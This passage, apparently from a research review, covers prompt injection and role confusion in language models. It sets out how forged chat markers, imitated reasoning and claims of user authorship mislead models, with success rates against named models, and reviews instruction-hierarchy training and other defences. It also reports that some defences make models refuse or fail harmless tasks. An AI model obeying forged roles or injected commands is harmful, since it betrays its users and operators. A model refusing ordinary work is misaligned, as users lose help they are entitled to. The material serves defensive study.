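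Qwen seems to rely on reasoning to read imitated markers as role markers. When Zhan and colleagues switched off its reasoning, the success rate with imitated markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The rate with real markers rose slightly, so real special tokens evidently work on this model without reasoning.

The authority of real role markers seems to come from post-training. Zhan and colleagues compared three chat models with their pretrained versions. All three chat models favored the real markers, and none of the pretrained versions did. Post-training places special tokens only at genuine boundaries, so a model can learn to treat them as a reliable sign of a new speaker.

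Correct tokenisation denies special tokens to an attacker who just copies the template, but a persistent attacker can recover most of their effect. A model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. On Llama, the attack remained as effective when a special token's vector was replaced with that of the most similar ordinary token. Zhan and colleagues then searched more than 100 alternative spellings of the markers for each model, none of which contained a special token. Attacks using the best spelling succeeded 92.2% of the time on Llama, compared with 98.0% for attacks using real special tokens. On GLM-4.5, the figures were 70.4% and 72.0%.

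Edelman and colleagues cite this study as finding the attack less effective without true special tokens, and say that current models are still vulnerable when the attack is "implemented correctly". The two findings are compatible because Edelman and colleagues tested only imitations, so their results can't show what real special tokens would have added. That leaves open why imitations worked so much better on their models than on three of the four in the table.

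The content of the forged text may be part of the answer. Zhan and colleagues mostly used a fixed block with a forged system message, while Edelman and colleagues continued the conversation up to a new user request. When Zhan and colleagues tried a forged assistant reply followed by a user request on Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time with either real or imitated markers. On GLM-4.5, changing the forged system message to a user message raised the success rate with imitated markers from about 11% to 36%. But neither change helped much on Llama, where the forged reply and request succeeded 45% of the time with imitated markers and 100% with real ones.

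The models also differ, and frontier models may be better at recognizing a conversation from its text alone, which would fit the effect of reasoning on Qwen. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the imitation worked slightly less often on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 than on the smaller version.

On AgentDojo, Zhan and colleagues' attack succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time even with real special tokens, depending on the model and the kind of task. They didn't measure how often the models completed these tasks when a user genuinely requested them, so some of the failures may involve tasks the model would have failed anyway. But this can't explain the gap between real and imitated markers, because they tested both on the same tasks.

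Outsiders can't see how a closed service tokenises its input, so Edelman and colleagues' markers may also have become special tokens somewhere. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all need to have the fault, and the forged text would have to match each company's unpublished markers exactly. Running the same forged conversations on open models, once with special tokens and once with ordinary ones, would show how much of the difference comes from the attack and how much from the models.

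## How does a model decide who is speaking?

A model could ignore imitated markers by always reading the role name after the last real special token. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can follow this rule with one attention head per layer.

In this construction, the first-layer head attends to the token just before each position, so the position of a role name such as "tool" records whether an opening marker came directly before it. The second-layer head attends to the latest role name recorded as following a marker and reads the role from it. A number η, from 0 to 1, sets how much an imitated marker counts. When η is 0, only real markers count, and the model always identifies the true role. Imitations count fully when η is 1, so the model identifies whatever role an attacker has typed.

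In a conversation without imitated markers, η has no effect on the model's internal states or its answer. Training on such conversations therefore can't push the model toward the correct setting.

The same network can also ignore the markers and guess from the words. It gives each token x the score

ℓ(x) = log [p_user(x) / p_tool(x)]

where the two probabilities measure how common the token is in user messages and in tool results. A word that is four times as common in user messages scores log 4, or about 1.39. The network averages the scores of nearby tokens, and a positive average points to the user. The table shows how each rule copes with different attacks.

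| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading words | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the words | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust any marker, real or imitated | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only real markers | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

A model that does well on ordinary conversations could be using any of these rules.

Edelman and colleagues also trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations. Nine in ten pretraining conversations had no markers, so the words were usually the only clue to the speaker. The models then trained on conversations with real special tokens. Afterwards they handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly, but they still misidentified the speaker when the words were misleading, and they attended almost entirely to nearby content. Real language models also train on a huge amount of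 unlabelled text before training on a chat template, which may leave them with the same reliance on content.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

To find out which cues a model uses, researchers need a way to measure the role it assigns to a piece of text. A linear probe trained on ordinary conversations may not distinguish style from role markers, because the two nearly always agree there. User turns tend to contain questions and reasoning turns contain analysis, so a probe could score well just by recognising questions.

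Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using text that belonged to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages, mostly from the web, and made five copies of each, marking one each as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. Because only the markers differed, a probe could tell the copies apart only by the markers' effect on the model's internal states. They also added filler text so that the probe couldn't rely on a passage's position in the sequence.

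The role probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For the internal state h at a token, it gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

where the weights w and b come from training and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability for the user "Userness".

They first applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it read a short conversation about gardening. They tested three versions of the conversation: one with the correct markers, one with no markers, and one with all the text inside a single user turn. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to the original role of each piece of text.

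| Markers | Reasoning text | User text | Assistant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything marked as the user's | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The probe had learned only how markers affect the model's internal states, yet it identified the reasoning just as well without them. Even inside a user turn, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't distinguish between text that is marked as reasoning and text that sounds like it. Markers and style both move the model's internal state in the same direction, and style moves it further. They call the resulting misattribution role confusion.

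Because one conversation is weak evidence, a larger version of the test used 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. It placed the users' messages inside tool markers, as in a prompt injection. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. The markers did lower Userness somewhat, from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b.

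The result for reasoning may be less general. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), a longer write-up of the work by Ye and colleagues, reports that linear probes separated user from assistant text well in every model tested. The probes separated reasoning well in fewer models, and unusually well in gpt-oss-20b.

### Forged reasoning

If a model identifies its reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to write text that the model treats as its own conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection. For each request, another language model wrote a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The researchers then sent the request and the passage in one user message.

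Without the forged reasoning, the six OpenAI models tested complied with 0–4% of the requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%. The attack also worked on three models from other companies, with success rates of 74–92%.

Forged reasoning also worked when it arrived through a tool. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning that approved the upload, the rates rose to 56–70%.

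Ye and colleagues tested whether persuasive arguments, rather than confusion about roles, could explain these results. They replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument evidently mattered very little.

The style of the forged passages strongly affected their success rate. When a language model rewrote each one in ordinary prose but kept the same justification, the average rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

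| Version of the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| All reasoning style removed | 20% | 10% |

Replacing a two-word phrase cut the success rate by 19 percentage points. Even a space can matter. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts immediately after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Only the token without the space raised CoTness strongly.

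The paper attributes the table's results to gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate was above 80% in the main test, and the table's 61% and 10% are also the averages across all the models. The order of the rows is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

The original forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries exaggerate the features that mark a text as reasoning. They also say that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack, apparently by detecting that the text doesn't sound like their own reasoning. This defense still relies on style, so an attacker with a better imitation might get past it.

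### Claiming to be the user

Users have no uniform style, so Ye and colleagues needed another way to vary how much an injected command seemed to come from the user. They kept the command fixed and wrote 212 wrappers for it. Some stated who had supposedly written the command, some borrowed the layout of other models' chat templates, and some gave no information about the speaker. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b then read the wrapped command in a web page.

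Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. So a plain-text claim about the source had a similar effect to a real marker. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

The wrappers that named the user might simply have been better attacks. To separate this from Userness, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the results:

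log [p / (1 − p)] = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84D_user − 0.64D_tool

Here p is the probability of success and U is the Userness of the command. D_user is 1 if the wrapper named the user, D_tool is 1 if it named a tool, and each is otherwise 0. Among wrappers that named the same role, raising Userness by 10 percentage points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601). So the probe's reading helped predict success beyond the role named in the wrapper.

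### Misleading content and fake structure

Edelman and colleagues designed a test called "Who Said What" to measure separately how much forged reasoning misleads a model through its content and how much imitated markers mislead it through structure. They gave a model a finished conversation, chose a few words that appeared in it only once, and asked it whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "Yes" or "No".

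To test misleading content, they joined consecutive messages from real agent conversations into one message, with no markers between them, and asked about a part that had originally come from a different role. To test fake structure, they inserted fake markers into conversations where every message was filled with random web text, so the words gave no hint of the speaker.

Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure, and Qwen3.5-27B got every question wrong in both tests. A forged conversation that combines fake structure with misleading content can therefore work on models with different weaknesses, which may be why Edelman and colleagues' attacks impersonated the user so reliably.

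The differences between models are uncertain, because the results changed with the wording of the question. The two tests also differ in difficulty. The figures for fake structure are closer to a worst case, because they come from the most effective of several marker styles tried on each model.

### Position and written labels

A text's position in the conversation also affects the role a model gives it. When Ye and colleagues removed the role markers from conversations and shuffled the turns, a probe on gpt-oss-20b scored the earliest text as almost certainly the system's, and the score fell steadily as the conversation went on. When they inserted a real system message, with its correct markers, 100 tokens in, the probe gave it a system score of only 5%. They tested this on one model and note that companies train their models on system messages in very different ways.

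Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied how position affects behavior. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 short tasks with conflicting instructions, such as different rules for capitalising the names in a data record, and reviewed the results. They kept each instruction's wording the same and changed its position, its role, or a written label of its source. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies.

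When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies where they followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, the figure was 23–63%. Splitting the same instructions across messages could therefore change which one models usually followed.

When a system message at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later instruction from another source, the Qwen models usually followed the later instruction. Excluding replies that followed neither, the Qwen 3 family followed the system message 6–17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 did so 12–42% of the time. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by role, followed it more often, at 63% for gpt-oss-20b and 76% for gpt-oss-120b. Including the replies that followed neither instruction lowers the gpt-oss rates to 35% and 51%.

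Laddha and colleagues then moved the system instruction into a user message and labelled it as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the labelled text more often than the real system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

This may mean that a written claim of authority influences the model more than the real role does, but it could also be an effect of where the instruction sat relative to the tool descriptions. The templates place those descriptions in the system or developer turn, so moving the instruction also changed its position relative to them. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the real system role did not do worse in any configuration.

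The gpt-oss models responded to the real role in some cases. When the operator's instruction came last, they followed it over the conflicting one about 88% of the time if it was in the developer role, compared with 54–63% if it was labelled text in a user message.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, also measured how much authority the system role adds. They gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in a data format or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, then put both in the user message for comparison. The effect of the system role is

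Δ = S_separate − S_together

where S_separate is how often the model followed the system instruction, and S_together is how often it followed the same instruction when both were in the user message.

The system role raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 points in gpt-oss-20b. It lowered compliance by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts. Llama could follow the instructions, since every model obeyed them at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. The system role had almost no effect on Gemma-3-27B, probably because that model's template has no system role and puts the system text in the user turn.

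A change of language can also serve as a weak cue. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the conflicting one was in a different language. The average gain was 3 percentage points.

### From a probe to a cause

Ye and colleagues argue that style causes role confusion, which in turn causes the attack to succeed. Their rewriting experiment is good evidence that style affects success, because it changed the style and kept the justification. But style may affect success by some route other than role confusion. A passage of clipped reasoning might lead the model to continue in the same style and reach the same conclusion, even if it doesn't mistake the passage for its own. Removing that style would then lower both CoTness and the success rate without one causing the other.

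The same problem affects the overall relation between CoTness and success. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-CoTness group to 90% in the highest. Half of those attempts used the original forgeries and half used the rewritten ones, so much of the trend may reflect the difference between the two versions. The agent experiment is stronger evidence because the command never changed, but its wrappers could also have affected the model in ways unrelated to roles.

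A more direct test would leave the text unchanged and change the model's internal state along the role direction. If lowering the CoTness of a forged passage stopped the attack, and equally large changes in other directions didn't, that would support the causal account. Ye and colleagues report no such intervention.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues did intervene, though on a different property. They trained probes to predict from Llama-3.1-8B's internal state, just before its reply, whether it would follow the system or the user. The best probe reached 97% accuracy, with the two outcomes weighted equally, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and how the prompt presented it. So the internal state contained information beyond those two factors about which side the model would follow, even though it usually didn't follow the system.

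They then tried to change the outcome by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the internal state. On four of the conflicts, the model normally followed the system instruction in 13.2% of coherent replies. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to 15.6%. Adding the average of the directions from four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. A direction can therefore predict a model's behavior very well and have little influence on it. This experiment used only one model, but it shows why an accurate role probe doesn't prove that the model acts on what the probe detects.

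A probe can also be accurate for a trivial reason. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Jun Wen Leong (2026) trained probes to tell whether text came from the system, the user, a retrieved document or the model's saved memory. The probes reached 97.5–100% accuracy on four open-weight models, but were already nearly that accurate at layer 0, before the network had done much processing. Removing the markers and separators reduced accuracy to chance, so the probes may have been detecting little more than formatting. In 1,895 trials, pushing the models' internal states along the source directions never changed whether they mentioned a particular tool.

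Ye and colleagues' probes kept working without markers, so formatting alone can't explain their results. Leong's texts may have lacked the differences in style that the gardening conversation had. Neither study shows that changing the perceived role changes what a model does.

Zhan and colleagues' comparison of real and imitated markers also shows that style can't be the whole explanation. On three of their four models, the same forged text worked much better with real special tokens than with imitated ones, so those models must have been using the tokens as evidence of who was speaking.

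### Misperceiving a role or ignoring it

An agent that obeys a command in a web page may have misidentified the command as the user's, or it may have correctly classified it as tool output and obeyed anyway. A clearer signal of the true role could help with the first problem, but the second requires training the model on how much authority that role carries.

Edelman and colleagues found evidence of misperception by asking two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, about the source of text in tool results. The models attributed part of a tool result to a source other than the tool only when that part was an injection that had fooled them. In a second version, the injection also told the model to say that everything came from a tool. Gemma gave that answer every time, and Qwen gave it 75% of the time. A model's answer about a text's source can therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated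 to how it perceived the text.

Warning models about forged reasoning doesn't seem to help much. In an informal follow-up, Ye and colleagues added a system message telling the models to look out for it. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b and fell by 5 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the forgery, as one would expect if they were mistaken about where it came from.

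The first version of Leong's paper seemed to show the opposite fault: models recognised a forged claim of authority and then acted on it. Leong has since withdrawn that conclusion. The keyword search meant to detect recognition mostly matched phrases with the opposite meaning. Two judges who read 150 replies from GPT-4.1-mini without knowing the original scores found at most one that called the claim fabricated. In a new run, only 25 of the 509 replies that carried out the forged instruction also expressed doubt about it.

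Real system and user messages can also conflict without either one imitating another role. Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion could explain the model's behavior in these cases too, using 160 prompts on gpt-oss-20b. They used the ratio of the system and user scores to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's. Given one randomly drawn case of each outcome, their prediction ranked the pair correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for prompt length alone and 50% for guessing. Misperception may account for some of these failures, but the prediction is imprecise enough that in many others the model may perceive the roles correctly and still follow the wrong one.

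## Does training models to respect roles solve the problem?

Ordinary conversations don't require a model to distinguish real role markers from imitations, or text the user sent from text that only sounds like the user. Developers can make these distinctions necessary by training on conversations in which the roles conflict and rewarding the model for following the right one. Wallace and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, when they introduced the instruction hierarchy.

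The training used two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions were compatible parts of a single request, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", spread across different roles. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

To get the right answers for tasks such as summarising, they gave a model a temporary system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as part of the text. They threw out cases where the injection still worked, then trained on the remaining answers without the temporary message. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write injections that fooled the original one.

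Training on the hierarchy examples improved resistance to system message extraction by 63% compared with a model that had the same training without them. The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks, password theft and injections through tools other than the browser out of the training data, and resistance to these also improved, by up to 34%. The model also refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were designed to resemble attacks.

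Oddly, though, the jailbreak tests put the jailbreak in the system message, the most trusted role, according to the paper's appendix. If that description is right, the model can't have resisted by giving the text lower priority. It must have reacted to the content, which is useful but doesn't show that it had learned to respect roles.

### What newer training has achieved

Guo and colleagues built their 2026 dataset, IH-Challenge, to make this kind of training harder to game. Each task has a high-ranking instruction that a short program can check, such as to include the word "kiwi" or never reveal a PIN. An attacker model writes a conflicting message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Some tasks also penalize refusal, for example when a password looks secret but the system message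 says it isn't.

Training GPT-5-Mini on these tasks raised its average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on an internal test of prompt injection rose from 44% to 100%. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. Training modestly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat, from 71% to 66%, and its score for matching users' preferences, from 0.46 to 0.40.

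Two details suggest that the model learned something less general than a ranking of roles. Its score stayed at 86% on conflicts between the system and the developer, but rose to 95% on conflicts between either of them and the user. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalize refusal, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model can evidently score high on robustness partly by refusing too much.

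Other training sets cover more kinds of conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) had Claude rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system message, then rewarded models for reasoning about the conflict before answering. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, so ten pairs of levels can conflict. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that the existing sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no examples in which two roles set entirely different goals. Adding such examples improved adherence to the hierarchy, including on realistic tasks that the models hadn't trained on.

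Developers now report very good results on familiar attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August release, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known injections in the output of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services. Scores on this test had little room to improve, since GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998 and GPT-5.5 Instant 1.000. But GPT-5.4, numbered between those two, followed every forged request in Edelman and colleagues' testbed.

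New attacks are a harder test. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. It found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come from the user. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, the attacks' average success rate was 3.77%. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

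All of these scores measure how often attacks fail. A model could score well either by reading roles correctly or by recognising what attacks look like.

### Cues that models learn in place of roles

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a test to tell these two explanations apart. They wrote system messages that told a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They then added an instruction to ignore those limits, either in the user's message or in the system message. A model that distinguishes between roles should obey the added instruction more often when it is in the system message.

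The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the added instruction came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the system. After fine-tuning on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' method, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Refusing isn't clearly wrong when the added instruction comes from the system, because the system message then contradicts itself. But the gap between the roles shrank from 26 percentage points to less than one, so the training made the model less sensitive to roles.

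Attacks normally appear only in low-ranking messages, in both training and testing, so a model can do well by recognising them. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues trained on harmless data and kept attacks for the tests. Every system message set a task, and every user message was text that could also pass for an instruction. For example, if the system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the model had to reply "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question.

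They trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 such examples and tested it as a password checker, using attacks that players had written for two online games. Training greatly improved the results, but some simple attacks still worked. The model complied when a user asked it to check the grammar of the phrase "Access Granted" and repeat it if correct. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that system messages had set in training, so the model may have obeyed the request because of the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed, which supports this explanation.

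They then added swapped examples to the training data. This removed the first shortcut but exposed a second, in which the model treated whatever came earliest in the conversation as the trusted instruction. When a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the password task, the model's success rate on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting them after the task did much less harm. Inserting blank tokens before the task, or changing only its position numbers, also made the model gradually stop treating it as an instruction, so distance from the start of the text was enough to cause the failure.

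The proposed fix uses those position numbers, which tell a transformer where each token sits. Normally the count runs on from one message to the next. Wang and colleagues left a gap of size d between the system and user messages. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token is at

k + 1 + d

With k = 8 and d = 512, the user's message starts at position 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same. The software adds the gap, so a user can't create or remove it by typing.

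The table shows how often Llama-3-8B resisted each attack. Extraction attacks are attempts to make the model reveal its instructions, and hijacking attacks are attempts to make it grant access.

| Attack | No extra training | Harmless examples | Harmless examples and position gap | Harmless and swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
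| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The swapped examples matched or beat the gap on every attack, so these figures alone give little reason to prefer the gap. The gap did help against the second shortcut. When Wang and colleagues combined it with the swapped examples, Llama and Gemma models handled extra text before the task better than models without the gap. Retraining the role markers had little effect. The experiments used only two roles and one message from each, so they don't show how the gap would work in a long conversation with many tool results.

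Wang and colleagues argue that adding examples for each new shortcut leads to endless patching, and two later studies found more shortcuts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a model to resist injections. They gave the models prompts containing two harmless questions. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Attacks usually come late in the training prompts, so the model seems to have learned to treat whatever comes last as an attack. Inserting a single word that is common in attacks into a harmless prompt could also raise refusals by up to 50%.

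In agents, this kind of training can cause models to fail ordinary tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models with such defences failed 47–77% of harmless tasks at the first step, compared with 3% for the undefended model. The defended models had not yet read any outside content, so suspicious text in a tool result can't explain the failures.

### Training against one kind of forgery

Edelman and colleagues tested whether resistance to one kind of forgery carries over to another. After ordinary training, their two-layer toy models used the words to judge who was speaking, and they resisted imitated markers when the words did not support the forgery. The researchers then trained the models adversarially. In half of the conversations, user messages sounded like tool results or tool results sounded like user messages, but the correct response still depended on the true role.

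The models learned to ignore misleading words, but they became vulnerable to fake markers. Their attention moved from nearby words to the latest role name that followed a marker, real or fake. Attacks that combined misleading words with fake markers worked almost as well as before. The adversarial examples contained no fake markers, so a model that relied on all markers did as well in training as one that relied only on real ones.

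Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to judge whether a message was a tool result. They trained one copy on misleading content and the other on fake markers. The table shows how often each copy answered correctly on forgeries it had not been trained on.

| Test | Original | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
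| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own style | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in six other styles | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training on misleading content helped a little against unfamiliar markers but not at all against imitations of Qwen's own. Training on fake markers did not help against misleading content. But the copy trained on four styles of fake marker also resisted seven styles it had never encountered, so it had learned more than specific strings. Edelman and colleagues do not report training a copy on both kinds of forgery. The test measured only whether the model could name the source of a message, and a model that always names it correctly might still obey an injected command.

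Adversarial training can look effective when the test attacks match the training attacks, as an earlier experiment shows. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tried to protect Vicuna, the weakest model in their study, from missing templates, foreign templates and prefilled replies. They used 60% of their examples for training and the rest for testing. Self-Reminder adds a system message asking the model to be responsible, and SafeDecoding lowers the probability of unsafe tokens as the model writes. The attack columns show how often a reply contained no stock refusal. The last column shows the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades out of 10.

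| Defence | No template | ChatML template | Generic prefill | Tailored prefill | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 52.3% | 98.5% | 90.4% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 3.8% | 78.8% | 70.4% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 75.4% | 5.0% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 1.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 6.02 |

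Twenty passes through the training data cut every attack's success rate to below 6%. Vicuna's MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02, which Jiang and colleagues call a significant degradation. They say the drop took the model from about the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 to below the 7-billion-parameter version.

That description seems too strong. The score fell by 0.26 points, or about 4%, and the paper gives no error bars. The comparison with Llama-2 may reflect how closely these models score on MT-Bench as much as how far Vicuna fell. Self-Reminder and SafeDecoding, which left most of the prefill attacks working, lowered the score by 0.21 and 0.35 points. All four defended versions scored below the original, so some loss is likely, but the experiment doesn't show that it is large.

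The near-zero attack rates don't show how Vicuna would handle a different kind of attack, because the test attacks were of the same kinds as the training attacks. The tests of the recovery training described earlier had the same limitation.

### Warning the model in the system prompt

Adding a warning to the system prompt takes much less work than retraining. Self-Reminder, one such warning, worked far better against template changes than against prefills. With a tailored prefill, it reduced the share of answers that the safety classifier labeled harmful only from 88.5% to 86.2%.

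Wallace and colleagues also tried explaining the instruction hierarchy to GPT-3.5 Turbo in a system message that listed the priority of each role. Training worked much better than the explanation, but combining the two sometimes worked best.

Warnings helped even less against forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues tried one, which made no difference on gpt-oss-20b and lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini.

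Warnings can work, as Anil and colleagues' warning stopped nearly all of their attacks that used invented exchanges. It may have worked because a prompt with 205 harmful exchanges in a row is easy to recognise once someone has described the attack. But to act on a warning about forged reasoning, the model has to identify text that it already takes for its own, which it can't do reliably.

Warnings in the prompt add less to a model already trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues tried several additions, including a statement of the hierarchy in the system prompt and a reminder of the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one. Most helped the original GPT-5-Mini. After hierarchy training, they gave little further protection and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust.

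### Would broader training data be enough?

One view is that these failures come from gaps in the data that developers can fill. Guo and colleagues trained their model on simple, narrow tasks, yet the model also improved at safety decisions that no short program could check. It became better at resisting a held-out attack that used a fake system message, but it may already have been trained on similar forgeries, because the attacker in training could choose its own methods.

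*LocalAlign* (2026) argues that earlier defences trained models on weak attacks. Adversarial training in other areas of machine learning searches for the inputs that most increase the model's loss, while many defences against prompt injection use commands that people wrote by hand or built from templates. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red can find attacks that people miss and keep adapting as the model improves. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on examples of role spoofing might entirely solve the type of spoofing they studied.

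Even so, they call adding more edge cases a brittle solution, because it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn a reliable rule. Chen and colleagues' result supports both views. Adding a missing type of conflict helped, but datasets from two large companies had left that type out. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen copy of their improved model, and the attacker's success rate rose steadily as it learned. It had much more practice than most real attackers would get, but its success showed that the model still had weaknesses.

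The evidence so far supports a limited version of the first view. Training carries over well to new examples of a familiar kind of attack, but much less reliably to other kinds. Training on broader data should keep lowering the success rate of attacks, but an attacker needs only one kind that the data left out. A model can also score well either by reading roles or by recognising attacks, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. More informative tests would put identical text in different roles, as Wang and colleagues did, or test on a whole category of forgery excluded from training.

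### Training the user's turn

All the training described here scores only what the model writes as the assistant. The new examples put forged markers, conflicting instructions and misleading text into other roles, but the model only learns how to respond to them. After pretraining their toy models, Edelman and colleagues also counted only the assistant's words in the loss, which they describe as how real post-training works. These methods therefore address how far a model trusts what it reads, but don't directly train what it writes when it continues the user's message.

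A developer could extend safety training to the user's turn by having the model write user messages during reinforcement learning and penalising the dangerous ones. This could conflict with other safety work. OpenAI, for instance, uses simulated adversarial users to test how its models handle long conversations about self-harm and mental health, and a model that refused to write such users' messages couldn't be used for these tests. Penalising only working instructions for causing harm, in any role, would avoid most of this conflict, because a simulated user can ask for something dangerous without explaining how to do it.

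## Can roles be encoded so that text cannot imitate them?

The software that builds a prompt knows the true role of every token, but a chat template marks it only at the boundaries between turns. A model could instead receive the role with every token, through a channel that users and web pages can't write to. The simplest way is to change the model's input. A transformer normally looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The modified model adds a second vector for the role:

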